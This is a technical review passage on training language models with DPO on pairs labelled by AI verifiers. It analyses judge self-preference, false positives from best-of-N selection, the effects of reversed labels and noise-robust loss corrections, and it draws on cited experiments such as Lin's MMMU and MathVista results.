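Awuni and colleagues tested more directly whether judges favour their own model family. They used four families of open models, and no judge scored its own answers. A judge may often choose its own family's answers because they are better, so they held the answering family fixed and changed the judge. Every family did better with its own family's judge than with the other three, by 3.4 percentage points for Llama and up to 8.4 for Gemma. Adding human quality labels to the analysis didn't reduce the effect, although the two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the items.

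Familiarity may explain much of the family effect. The judge assigned about twice the probability to a typical token in an answer from its own family as to one in an answer from another family. Adjusting for this difference reduced the effect by 61%, which supports this explanation but doesn't establish the cause.

Judges vary widely in how they rate their own answers. After adjusting for quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, weaker Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. In *UDA* (2025), judges' ratings of their own answers on the ArenaHard benchmark ranged from 38% below to 90% above other judges' ratings.

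In preference training, both answers in a pair come from the same learner, so an equal bonus for the learner's model family would not change their ranking. The greater danger is that the verifier ranks the learner's more familiar answers above its less familiar ones, or accepts mistakes that it and the learner both make. A verifier from another family should reduce these risks, but Kohli's results suggest that many shared mistakes would remain.

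### Confidence and human agreement

If a judge's confidence tracked its accuracy, a developer could discard the doubtful pairs or give them less weight. Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026) developed *TUR-DPO*, a version of DPO that gives less weight to uncertain pairs. They calibrated a judge on 200 human-labelled examples from each subject area, then compared its confidence with human preferences. Humans agreed with the judge 72% of the time when its confidence was 0.61, 78% at 0.69, 84% at 0.79 and 90% at 0.88.

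The confidence scores therefore ranked the pairs sensibly and were, if anything, slightly too low. But people still disagreed with about one in ten of the judge's choices at a confidence of 0.88, and a choice that people agree with can still be wrong. Abas and colleagues also found that judges sometimes rewarded fluent but poorly supported claims that people marked down, particularly claims about obscure subjects. A confidence filter would not necessarily remove this systematic error.

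Agreement within a panel is a similar signal. Kohli's nine judges were right on 90.9% of the items where they all agreed and on 63.1% of the rest. Both signals helped on average, unlike the margin filter in Lin's MMMU experiment.

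## How choosing the top-scored answer selects for errors

A verifier that accepts only 5% of wrong answers can still produce preference pairs in which most of the chosen answers are wrong. This happens on hard questions, where the learner writes many wrong answers and few right ones. Let a be the learner's chance of answering a question correctly and e the chance that a wrong answer passes, and assume for now that every right answer passes. The share of passing answers that are wrong is then

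(1 − a)e / (a + (1 − a)e)

The numerator is the chance that an answer is wrong and passes, and the denominator is the chance that it passes. With e = 0.05, the share is about 5% when the learner is right half the time (a = 0.5), 31% when a = 0.1 and 83% when a = 0.01. In the last case, 1,000 samples contain about 10 right answers and 50 wrong ones that pass. False negatives raise the share because they remove only right answers from the passing group. If the verifier also rejected half of the right answers, the share at a = 0.1 would rise from 31% to 47%.

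The number of samples doesn't appear in the formula. If all passing answers get the same score and the training code picks one at random, the pick is as likely to be wrong with 16 samples as with two. But taking more samples changes which questions yield a pair.

### Questions that pass only after many tries

Suppose a training set has 500 medium questions with a = 0.5 and 500 hard ones with a = 0.01, and e is 0.05 for both. A question yields a pair if at least one answer passes and at least one fails. The expected numbers are:

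| | 2 answers per question | 16 answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs from medium questions | 249 | 500 |
| Pairs from hard questions | 56 | 313 |
| Chosen answers that are right | 247 | 529 |
| Chosen answers that are wrong | 58 | 284 |
| Share of chosen answers that are wrong | 19% | 35% |

The extra samples double the number of correct answers chosen but increase the number of wrong ones fivefold, because most of the new pairs come from hard questions.

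Rao and colleagues prove a general version of this in their paper on PACE, a training method that uses few samples. When a question's first passing answer comes on the Kth attempt, the expected share of false positives among such answers rises with K. The proof assumes that e is the same for every question and that the verifier never rejects a right answer. A simple estimate sets the pass rate to 1/K and solves for a. With e = 0.05, about 5% of these answers are wrong at K = 2, 16% at K = 4, 37% at K = 8 and 79% at K = 16. From K = 20 on, false positives alone would produce a pass rate of at least 1/K, so the estimate of a is zero and every passing answer counts as wrong.

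They also tested the prediction on real answers. Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight answers to each problem, and an answer checker compared them with the key. The researchers grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both a passing and a failing answer. Three mathematicians with PhDs then graded 100 passing answers from each group, one grader per answer, without knowing which group an answer came from. Two language models graded 1,000 from each group. These are the shares of passing answers that each judged to be wrong:

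| Attempts needed | Human graders | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

"Wrong" here must mostly mean badly reasoned, since the checker had already matched the final answers to the key. The model graders had instructions to fail any answer with a serious gap in its reasoning, and the human graders presumably used a similar standard. A developer who cares only whether the final answer is right would count far fewer false positives.

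With 100 answers per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could be chance, but the rise to 49% is probably real. The rise is in the direction the simple estimate predicts but much smaller, perhaps because e varies between questions. Under that estimate, if 28% of answers are wrong when one attempt in two passes, e must be about 0.22, and about 84% should be wrong when one attempt in four passes. The model graders found the same trend but flagged only about a quarter to a half as many answers as the human graders, so an audit by a model could badly understate the problem.

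### The highest of many noisy scores

When a verifier gives graded scores, each contains some error, and the highest of many tends to belong to an answer the verifier has overrated. Suppose right answers score 1 on average and wrong answers score 0, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1. A right answer outscores a single wrong answer 76% of the time. It outscores all of 15 wrong answers only 26% of the time, because the highest of their scores averages about 1.7, so about three-quarters of the chosen answers are wrong. The verifier still helps, since a random pick from the 16 would be right only 6% of the time.

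Drawing more samples can make the top-scored answer more or less likely to be right. If the learner sometimes gets the question right, a larger batch also contains more right answers, and some of those will score high by chance too. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) treat the choice as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. For normally distributed scores, the highest of K scores is roughly the mean plus the standard deviation times √(2 log K), so the standard deviation matters more relative to the mean as K grows.

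If right answers have the higher mean but the scores of wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with K and then falls towards zero. The two maxima cross at roughly

K = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

Suppose the mean scores of right and wrong answers are one point apart, and the scores of right answers have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, accuracy starts to decline at about 7 samples. If it is 1.25, the decline starts at about 3,000. A developer would therefore need very good estimates of the spread to predict where the decline begins.

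This pattern also occurs with real scores. Yano and colleagues used six reward models (networks trained to score answers) to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and answering model. Right answers had higher mean scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Accuracy kept rising with K in some settings and declined in others. They studied only the choice of an answer and did not train a learner on the chosen answers.

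In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) found that the top-scored answer can be either more or less reliable than one that simply passes a verifier. On MATH-500, the answer scored highest by a system combining many weak verifiers was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when choosing among answers that model judges accepted. On GPQA, a set of science questions, the highest-scoring answer was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for answers that passed a single judge call.

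Averaging repeated scores means that answers win by a lucky score less often, but it does little about mistakes that most judges share. In the same data, a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers passed at least six of eight judges. Taking a majority of nine judge calls instead of one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but had almost no effect on the final choice. On GPQA, however, nine calls improved accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points.

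### The limit on resampling

Researchers first studied this limit in systems that generate many answers and give the user one. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that, with enough samples, almost every problem had at least one right answer among them, but majority voting and selection by a reward model stopped improving before 100 samples. In Iyengar's analysis of Llama-3-8B answers to competition mathematics problems, the samples included a right answer for 98% of problems, but a majority vote was correct on about 43%.

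*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed why more computation can't close such a gap. The study had models write programs until one passed HumanEval's original tests, then checked that program with a much longer test suite. This procedure's accuracy can't exceed the share of passing programs that are right. If a stronger model beats that share on its first attempt, the weaker model can't match it, however many attempts it makes. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best maximum number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared. The models solved easy tasks early, so later attempts went to harder tasks, where false positives were more common. Stroebl and colleagues expected training data filtered by a verifier to suffer in the same way, but they did not test this.

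They also found that weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed. Using the same programs, Iyengar found that e, the share of wrong programs that pass, was higher for stronger models, rising from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can be true because the stronger model writes far fewer wrong programs. So e may rise as a learner improves, as the comparisons of model judges also suggested.

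*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the chance that the top-scoring answer is right when scores are graded and the number of samples grows. Let a be the chance that any one sampled answer is right, and r be how many times likelier a right answer is than a wrong one to get the verifier's very highest scores. The chance that the top-scoring answer is right then approaches ra / (ra + 1 − a). A verifier that passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones has r = 20, which gives 69% for a = 0.1 and 17% for a = 0.01. The corresponding chances of a wrong answer are the 31% and 83% given earlier.

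The limit on accuracy depends only on the highest scores, so a verifier that ranks ordinary answers well can still have a low limit. The limit is also hard to predict from small experiments. On one school mathematics question, several verifiers gave nearly the same accuracy with up to three samples, but their accuracies diverged with more.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that if a higher score always means an answer is more likely to be right, then more samples never reduce accuracy on any single question. The decline that Yano and colleagues describe occurs when this condition fails and the highest scores belong mostly to wrong answers. Even when the condition holds, extra samples can harm training, as in the table of medium and hard questions, because they add pairs from questions where the ceiling is low.

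The same limit may apply to reinforcement learning. Dorner and colleagues show that, with a pass/fail score and a penalty for moving away from the starting model that shrinks toward zero, the learner that is optimal under the training objective produces only passing answers, in the same relative proportions as the starting model. If 31% of the passing answers to a question were wrong before training, 31% of the optimal learner's answers would be wrong. Actual training may not reach this optimum.

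### Two to sixteen samples in training

Rao and colleagues tested the effect of K directly, with repeated rounds of DPO. Each of four rounds used 40,000 mathematics questions and an answer checker with a key. The chosen answer was a random one that passed and the rejected answer a random one that failed. These are the average accuracies on five benchmarks, in per cent, with PACE for comparison:

| Learner | Before training | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 | PACE |
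|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9 | 21.7 | 21.1 | 20.6 | 20.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.2 | 56.7 | 57.5 | 57.3 | 57.8 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.6 | 56.7 | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 57.6 |

Standard deviations over three runs were mostly below half a point. More samples hurt the Llama learner slightly, helped Qwen3-4B slightly and made almost no difference to Qwen3-8B. With 16 samples, the Llama learner peaked at 21.5% after one round and fell to 20.7% by the fourth.

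In a separate test, every Llama run used 5,000 pairs regardless of K. Accuracy was flat, between 21.3% and 21.4% for all four values of K, although Rao and colleagues describe a regression at 16 samples. If false positives from large K were doing serious harm, accuracy should have fallen in this test.

The second theoretical result in the paper concerns the size of the update, and holds even for a perfect verifier. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. To raise the chance of a right answer from a to a target t, the learner's distribution must move by at least

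t log(t / a) + (1 − t) log((1 − t) / (1 − a))

If a question yields a right answer only once in K attempts, a is about 1/K and the minimum divergence grows roughly as t log K. Raising the success rate to 50% requires a divergence of at least 0.14 if it starts at one in four, and at least 0.73 if it starts at one in sixteen. The measured divergence from the reference model rose from 0.0031 with two samples to 0.0071 with 16. But the run with 16 samples also had three times as many pairs and so about three times as many updates, which alone could explain the increase.

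### Correcting failed answers

PACE samples two answers per question. If one is right and one is wrong, they form an ordinary pair. If both are right, the question yields no pair. If both are wrong, PACE gives the learner one of its failed attempts and the correct final answer, and the learner writes a new solution. To check this solution, PACE removes its final answer and has the learner finish it from the reasoning alone. If the learner reaches the correct answer, the new solution becomes the chosen answer and a failed attempt becomes the rejected one. This takes at most three full solutions per question, instead of 16.

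The correction step helped only modestly. PACE scored 22.2% with the Llama learner, half a point above plain DPO with two samples, and each figure has a standard deviation of 0.5. PACE scored lower than plain DPO when the check on the reasoning was removed (21.0%) or when the failed attempt was left out of the prompt (18.0%).

Rao and colleagues also ran the methods with 20% of the answer keys replaced by "0". This is a systematic error, because an answer of 0 always passes on those questions. With 16 samples, the learner found an answer that matched the false key in 28.1% of cases, compared with 4.3% with two samples and 4.9% with PACE. Yet after four rounds, accuracy was 19.1% with 16 samples, 12.7% with two and 20.4% with PACE. Rao and colleagues attribute the low accuracy with two samples to a shortage of valid pairs, but the false keys reduced the number of pairs by only 12%, which seems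 too little to explain a fall of nine points from the result with clean keys.

PACE's correction step cannot be used in this form in a loop without labels, because both the rewriting and the check use the known answer. A developer could substitute the verifier's own solution, but whenever that solution was wrong, the learner would write arguments for a wrong answer.

### When more samples help

More samples help most when the learner rarely succeeds and the verifier rarely errs. If each sample has a chance a = 0.01 of being right, two samples contain a right answer 2% of the time and 16 samples 15% of the time. If e, the chance that the verifier passes a wrong answer, is 0.001 instead of 0.05, the share of wrong answers among those that pass falls from 83% to 9%, and most of the extra pairs are worth training on. As a rough guide, half of the passing answers are wrong when a equals e.

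The case for a larger K is also stronger in a loop that has no pass mark and always pairs the highest-scored answer with the lowest-scored, as Lin's does. Such a loop trains on hard questions whatever K is. With a = 0.1 and four samples, all the answers are wrong 66% of the time, so the chosen answer must be wrong. With 16 samples, this happens only 19% of the time, although the verifier has to pick out a right answer from a larger group.

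With a good enough verifier, a larger group also yields better chosen answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* gives this as the reason more candidates tend to help. Xiao and colleagues found steady gains from more samples once they stopped using the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one, but they caution that their method assumes a strong reward model. Even in Rao and colleagues' experiments, a small learner, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 33.7% with two samples and 36.3% with 16 after a single round of DPO without extended reasoning, while PACE reached 34.1%.

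Extra samples also give a better estimate of how often a question's answers pass, which a developer can use to drop suspect questions. If the learner can't solve a question at all and e is 0.05, at least one of 16 answers will pass 56% of the time, but four or more will pass less than 1% of the time. Requiring four passes would therefore remove nearly all such questions, but it would also remove many hard ones that the learner occasionally solves. This calculation assumes that the verifier's errors are independent. If the learner keeps making one mistake that the verifier always accepts, all 16 answers can be wrong and still pass.

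## What a wrong pair does to the learner

When a verifier chooses a wrong answer, the effect on the learner depends on the rejected answer. If the rejected answer is right, the pair is a preference reversal, and training pushes the learner directly away from the right answer. If both answers are wrong, training moves the learner from one mistake towards another, and it is harder to predict whether the right answer becomes more or less likely. Pairs with two wrong answers can be much more common than reversals. When Lin trained a model on illustrated science questions, the verifier chose a wrong answer in 52% of pairs. Reversals made up 10.8% of all pairs, and about 41% had two wrong answers.

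### The update from a reversal

For a single pair, DPO moves the learner's weights in the direction

β · σ(−βΔ) · ( ∇ log π(c | x) − ∇ log π(r | x) )

∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a small change of weights raises a quantity fastest. The bracketed term therefore raises the probability of the chosen answer c and lowers that of the rejected answer r. Δ is the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's. The factor σ(−βΔ) gives more weight to pairs whose answers the learner currently ranks in the opposite order from the label. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this factor could make the learner's output degenerate.

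If the verifier swaps the two labels, the bracket and Δ both change sign. At the start of training, Δ is 0 and the factor is 0.5 either way, so the reversed update is the exact negative of the correct one and cancels the update from one correctly labelled copy of the same pair.

Later in training, the reversed copy outweighs the correct one. If the learner favours the right answer by a gap of Δ, the correct copy has a factor of σ(−βΔ) and the reversed copy has a factor of σ(βΔ), which is e^(βΔ) times as large. With β at 0.1 and a gap of 10, the factors are 0.27 and 0.73, a ratio of 2.7. With a gap of 30, the ratio is about 20. Lin derives both results. They follow because DPO gives the most weight to pairs whose labels contradict the learner's current preference, and every reversed pair does so once the learner favours the right answer.

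In a reversal, the rejected answer is the right one, and suppressing it may do more damage than promoting the wrong one. In the DPO runs in *Surgical Post-Training* (2026), the log-ratios of chosen answers stopped growing late in training, while those of rejected answers fell steeply.

### Random and systematic reversals

If a share ρ of the pairs is reversed at random, the correct pairs contribute 1 − ρ of the useful update and the reversed pairs subtract ρ, which leaves 1 − 2ρ. The learner keeps 80% of the update with 10% reversals, 20% with 40%, and nothing with 50%. Below 50%, the average update still points in the same direction, so more data can make up for the loss. The number of pairs needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is 1.6 times as many at 10% reversals and 25 times as many at 40%.

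Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, tested random reversals by flipping up to half of the labels in clean data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to tell statements that fit a certain behaviour from statements that don't. When the model's internal representations of the two kinds of statement were far apart, accuracy on new statements fell little until the flip rate was high. When the representations were closer together, accuracy fell at lower flip rates. At a flip rate of 50%, accuracy was no better than chance in either case. The experiment tested only how well the model sorted statements, and a model that still ranks them correctly could write worse answers.

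The factor 1 − 2ρ applies at the start of training. As the gap Δ grows, reversed pairs gain weight relative to correctly ordered ones, until their effects cancel at e^(βΔ) = (1 − ρ)/ρ. With β at 0.1, this happens at a gap of about 22 if 10% of pairs are reversed and about 4 if 40% are. Random reversals therefore also limit how far the learner separates right answers from wrong ones.

Systematic reversals also change the direction of the update. Suppose each correct pair moves the learner one unit towards sound reasoning and each reversal moves it one unit away. If 40% of pairs are reversed at random, the average pair moves the learner 0.2 units towards sound reasoning. Now suppose the verifier reverses the same share of pairs, but only when the wrong answer ends with a confident summary, so each reversal also moves the learner one unit towards such summaries. The average pair then moves it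 0.2 units towards sound reasoning and 0.4 units towards confident summaries. This update points 63 degrees away from the right direction, and more data from the same verifier would bring the average closer to that angle instead of correcting it.

### When both answers are wrong

Training on a pair of wrong answers can indirectly change the right answer's probability, because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one. Suppose the learner gives the right answer 20% of the time, a common wrong answer 60% and a rarer wrong answer 20%. In a simplified model, an update doubles the chosen answer's share, halves the rejected answer's, and rescales all three to total 100%. The right answer then falls from 20% to 13% if the verifier chooses the common mistake, but rises to 22% if it chooses the rarer one. A verifier that makes the same mistakes as the learner will probably choose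 the common one.

Real learners use the same weights for every answer, so training on one pair can also change the probability of other answers. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that when the two answers in a pair are very similar, DPO can make both less likely. In a small test, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes". In a larger test, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own answers to unsafe requests. Both answers were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs, and the model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on two answers with the same mistake might also make both less likely. That would help if the lost probability went to the right answer, but nothing in the DPO loss makes this happen.

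Some experiments have found that a model can learn from pairs of wrong answers. *Varying Shades of Wrong* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could learn from the less wrong of two answers. If the shortest route between two points has length 5, for example, a route of length 8 is less wrong than one of length 11. Language models picked the less wrong answer up to 70.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. After DPO on 4,000 such pairs, Llama-3-8B gave up to 7.0% more right answers. The 7.0% figure is the best of several results, and each test set had only about 40 to 60 questions.

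Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a stranger result in *Decomposing the Delta*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model separately on four sets of answer pairs, one for each combination of right and wrong chosen and rejected answers. A smaller model wrote the answers, and all four sets covered the same 3,500 mathematics problems. Accuracy on mathematics tests rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% with every set, including the one made up entirely of reversals, where a wrong answer was chosen over a right one. The gain was largest when right answers were chosen over wrong ones and smallest when both answers were wrong.

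If a reversal only undid a correct pair, training on reversals alone should have lowered accuracy. One possible explanation is that both versions taught the learner to avoid something in the smaller model's writing that had little to do with the final answer. Also, a reversal exactly cancels a correct pair only at the first update, and accuracy after thousands of updates need not follow that pattern. The differences are small, so chance may explain much of the result. On science and engineering questions, the two versions with a wrong rejected answer scored 57.3% and 57.1%, and the two with a right rejected answer scored 56.7% and 56.6%. This fits the idea that the rejected answer matters most, but the gap is only about half a point.

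Given these results, it is hard to predict from the labels alone how much harm a set of wrong pairs will do. The results also come from a single batch of pairs, and a model other than the learner wrote most of them.

### The same recipe on two tasks

The September 2026 version of Lin's paper has the most direct evidence on a learner that trains on its own answers with a frozen verifier and no answer key. It uses three learners (Qwen3-VL-4B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B) and two verifiers (Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The unfiltered loop used four answers per question and a β of 0.1.

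On MathVista, the smallest learner with Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 8.0 points on held-out questions, close to its 9.6-point gain on the questions it trained on. For MMMU, Lin split 900 questions into 700 for training and 200 for testing, and ran all six combinations of learner and verifier. On average, accuracy rose by 3.52 points on the training questions and fell by 1.42 points on the held-out ones. The table shows held-out accuracy in per cent, averaged over 30 subjects. The second-to-last column is for training on only the pairs whose chosen answer got a high score, and the last is for training on pairs ordered by the answer key.

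| Learner | Verifier | Before | All pairs | High-scoring pairs | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.4 | 50.6 | 53.8 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.4 | 52.1 | 52.7 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6 | 45.3 | 49.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6 | 45.9 | 48.4 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.3 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 55.6 |
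| Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3 | 48.4 | 51.0 | 51.3 |
| Average change | | | −1.4 | +1.0 | +0.8 |

Lin calls this silent negative transfer, meaning that a verifier that worked on one task does harm on another, and accuracy on the training questions doesn't reveal it. But the verifier's errors explain only part of the result. With correct labels, the average gain was 6.67 points on the training questions and 0.80 on the held-out ones, a drop of 5.9 points. With the verifier's labels, the drop was 4.9 points. So most of the difference between training and held-out questions would have been there with a perfect verifier. The verifier's errors lowered the average gain by 3.2 points on the training questions and 2.2 on the held-out ones.

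The held-out test also has only 200 questions, so a drop of 1.42 points is about three questions. For a model that gets half the questions right, the standard error is about 3.5 points. Comparing two models on the same questions can be more precise, but if they differ on 40 of the 200, the standard error of the difference is still about 3.2 points. Averaging over six setups reduces the noise from individual training runs, but not from the choice of test questions, because all six setups share the same 200.

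One setup, the eight-billion-parameter learner with Gemini 2.5 Pro, accounts for more than half of the average loss. Without it, the average loss is 0.7 points. The same learner's two runs with correct labels finished at 55.6% and 51.3%. Both runs used the answer key to order the pairs, so the choice of verifier should have made little difference, and the 4.3-point gap is probably mostly chance. On the training questions, the run that finished lower had the higher score.

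Lin repeated the experiment on the illustrated science questions, with 600 for training and 300 held out. Accuracy rose by 5.1 points on the training questions and fell by 1.2 points, or about four questions, on the held-out set. Together, the results are good evidence that gains on training questions can fail to carry over to new ones, but weak evidence that the training made the learners worse.

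### Two alignments

Lin explains the difference between the tasks by comparing the directions of three updates: the update from the verifier's pairs on the training questions, the update that correct labels would give on the same questions, and the update that correct labels would give on the held-out questions. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. *Gradient fidelity*, F, is the cosine between the first update and the second. It is low when the verifier's errors change the update's direction. *Gradient transferability*, T, is the cosine between the second and the third. It is low when training on these questions, even with correct labels, would do little for new ones.

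If H is the cosine between the verifier's update and the held-out update, then

H ≥ F·T − √(1 − F²) · √(1 − T²)

The second term covers the worst case, in which the verifier's errors turn the update to the side of the correct direction exactly opposite the held-out direction. If the angles for F and T add up to less than 90 degrees, H must be positive, which means that a small enough update lowers the correct-label DPO loss on the held-out questions.

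These are the cosines at the start of training for the two setups in which Lin measured all of them:

| Setup | F | T | Lowest possible H | Measured H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista, Qwen3-VL-4B, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| MMMU, Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.38 | 0.31 | −0.76 | −0.13 |

The bound guarantees a positive H on MathVista but almost nothing on MMMU. A better verifier would hardly change that, because with T at 0.31, F would have to exceed 0.95 before the bound could rule out a negative H. A developer also needs an answer key to calculate F and T.

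The measured values partly fit the explanation. On MMMU, the correct update had a positive cosine with the held-out update, and the verifier's errors made it negative. Over training, H fell further, from −0.13 to −0.22. But the sign of H does not predict accuracy. In the same setup, keeping only the high-scoring pairs raised H to 0.22, and correct labels gave 0.31 by definition, but held-out accuracy still fell by 2.3 and 2.0 points, respectively. H describes the first small step on a loss, and accuracy after a full training run can move the other way.

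### Keeping pairs by the chosen answer's score

Lin's remedy, called Asymmetric Acceptance Gating, keeps a pair only if the verifier gives the chosen answer a high enough score (0.9 in the main experiments). A developer can also keep a fixed share of the pairs, those whose chosen answers score highest. Lin proves that, for any fixed share, ranking pairs by the true probability that the chosen answer is right gives the highest possible chosen-answer precision. Ranking by the verifier's score works equally well if it puts the pairs in the same order, even if the scores differ from the true probabilities.

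The usual alternative is to filter by the gap between the two scores. These are the shares of chosen answers that were right on MMMU, in per cent, for two setups:

| Pairs kept | 4B learner, by score | 4B learner, by gap | 8B learner, by score | 8B learner, by gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52 | 52 | 54 | 54 |
| 80% | 63 | 51 | 64 | 53 |
| 60% | 81 | 49 | 77 | 50 |
| 40% | 87 | 47 | 78 | 40 |

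The lowest scores were an especially good sign that the chosen answer was wrong. Out of 100 pairs for the smaller learner, 52 had a right chosen answer. Dropping the 20 lowest-scoring pairs removed about 18 wrong chosen answers and only 2 right ones. Many of the dropped pairs probably came from questions on which all four of the learner's answers were wrong, since this happened on 42% of questions.

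The gap filter probably lowered precision because of easy questions. If all four answers are right and score highly, the gap is small and the filter drops the pair, even though its chosen answer is right. The score filter keeps such pairs, which raises precision but does little to help the learner tell right answers from wrong ones. Chosen-answer precision can therefore make the score filter look more useful than it is. It also doesn't explain why the two tasks differed, because precision before any filtering was 52% on MathVista too, and training there worked.

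Yao and colleagues found the opposite, that the judge ordered pairs with wider gaps more accurately. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the order was correct for 54.7% of the half of pairs with the widest gaps and 59.0% of the top tenth. The findings are compatible because Yao and colleagues measured whether the judge chose the better of two wrong answers, while Lin measured whether the chosen answer was right.

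Training on score-filtered pairs beat training on unfiltered pairs on held-out questions in all six MMMU setups. If the two methods were equally good and the setups independent, a result this one-sided would occur about 3% of the time. The setups share learners, verifiers and test questions, so the evidence is weaker than that. The average gain over the starting models was 1.0 point, or about two questions. On the science questions, training on unfiltered pairs lost 1.2 points, while training on filtered pairs gained 2.3. The filter halved the share of reversals in the science pairs, from 10.8% to 5.4%, and cut the share of pairs with two wrong answers from about 41% to 29%, so most of the wrong pairs it removed were not reversals.

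A stricter filter also leaves fewer pairs. For the smaller learner with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gain on the MMMU training questions was 8.9 points when keeping 80% of the pairs, 10.8 with 60% and 7.1 with 20%. No threshold helps with a wrong answer that the verifier scores as highly as a right one.

### Robust DPO and other corrections

Instead of dropping doubtful pairs, a developer can change the loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that a known share ρ of the pairs are random reversals. If L(c, r) is the ordinary DPO loss and L(r, c) is the loss with the two labels swapped, their loss is

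L_robust = [ (1 − ρ) · L(c, r) − ρ · L(r, c) ] / (1 − 2ρ)

Averaged over random reversals at rate ρ, the robust DPO loss equals the ordinary DPO loss on correctly labelled pairs. For each pair, it is the ordinary loss minus ρβΔ/(1 − 2ρ), so it rewards widening the gap at a constant rate. The factor σ(−βΔ) in the update becomes σ(−βΔ) + ρ/(1 − 2ρ). The extra term is 0.125 when ρ is 0.1 and 2 when ρ is 0.4. Every pair gets the same addition, so robust DPO pushes harder in the wrong direction on each reversed pair than ordinary DPO does. It still helps overall because it also pushes harder on the correct pairs, which are the majority.

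Robust DPO works well when its assumptions hold. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small model to write positive film reviews after flipping 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 with ordinary DPO and 0.99 with robust DPO, the same as ordinary DPO achieved on clean labels. Conservative DPO, a simpler correction that adds the swapped loss instead of subtracting it, scored 0.83. Robust DPO's advantage was smaller on human preference data with an unknown amount of noise. Llama-2-7B's win rate improved by 51.2% over the starting model with robust DPO and by 45.8% with ordinary DPO.

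A verifier's errors fit these assumptions badly. At the start of training every pair has the same factor, so robust DPO only multiplies the whole update by 1/(1 − 2ρ). This can't correct the update's direction if systematic errors have changed it, and F stays the same. Robust DPO also assumes that one answer in each pair is truly better, so it can't handle two equally wrong answers. Its single ρ is also too high for easy questions and too low for hard ones.

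*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) addresses the last problem by estimating, for each pair, the probability that its labels are reversed. The update is zero when that probability is 0.5 and can change direction when it is higher. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) treat each pair as a mixture of three cases: correctly labelled, reversed, or tied, where ties include pairs whose answers are similarly bad. The loss swaps the labels for a likely reversal and pulls the gap between the two answers back towards zero for a likely tie.

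PLC-DPO checks each pair by comparing the learner's gap Δ with the average over recent pairs. If the gap strongly contradicts a label, the method treats the pair as a probable reversal. Across 57 combinations of model, dataset and test, answers from models trained this way beat those from ordinary DPO 60.5% of the time on average, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. In a loop with a frozen verifier, the weakness is that the method relies on the learner to detect wrong labels. When the learner and verifier share a mistake, the gap supports the wrong label, and the method counts the pair as correct.

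Two other remedies use the verifier's scores, as Lin's filter does. Confidence weighting keeps every pair but multiplies its loss by the chosen answer's score. Dual thresholds require a high score for the chosen answer and a low one for the rejected answer. The table shows how each rule treats three pairs:

| Chosen and rejected scores | Likely contents | Gap of at least 0.3 | Chosen at least 0.9 | Dual thresholds (0.9 and 0.1) | Confidence weighting | Robust DPO |
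|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05 | Right over wrong | Keep | Keep | Keep | 0.95 | Full weight |
| 0.95 and 0.85 | Two right answers | Drop | Keep | Drop | 0.95 | Full weight |
| 0.45 and 0.05 | Two wrong answers | Keep | Drop | Drop | 0.45 | Full weight |

Dual thresholds keep only the pair with a clear signal about correctness, but they leave the fewest pairs to train on. Confidence weighting gives the pair with two wrong answers about half the weight of the others, which may be too much if such pairs are as common as they were in Lin's data. Robust DPO doesn't use the scores, so it treats all three pairs alike.

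### The June version

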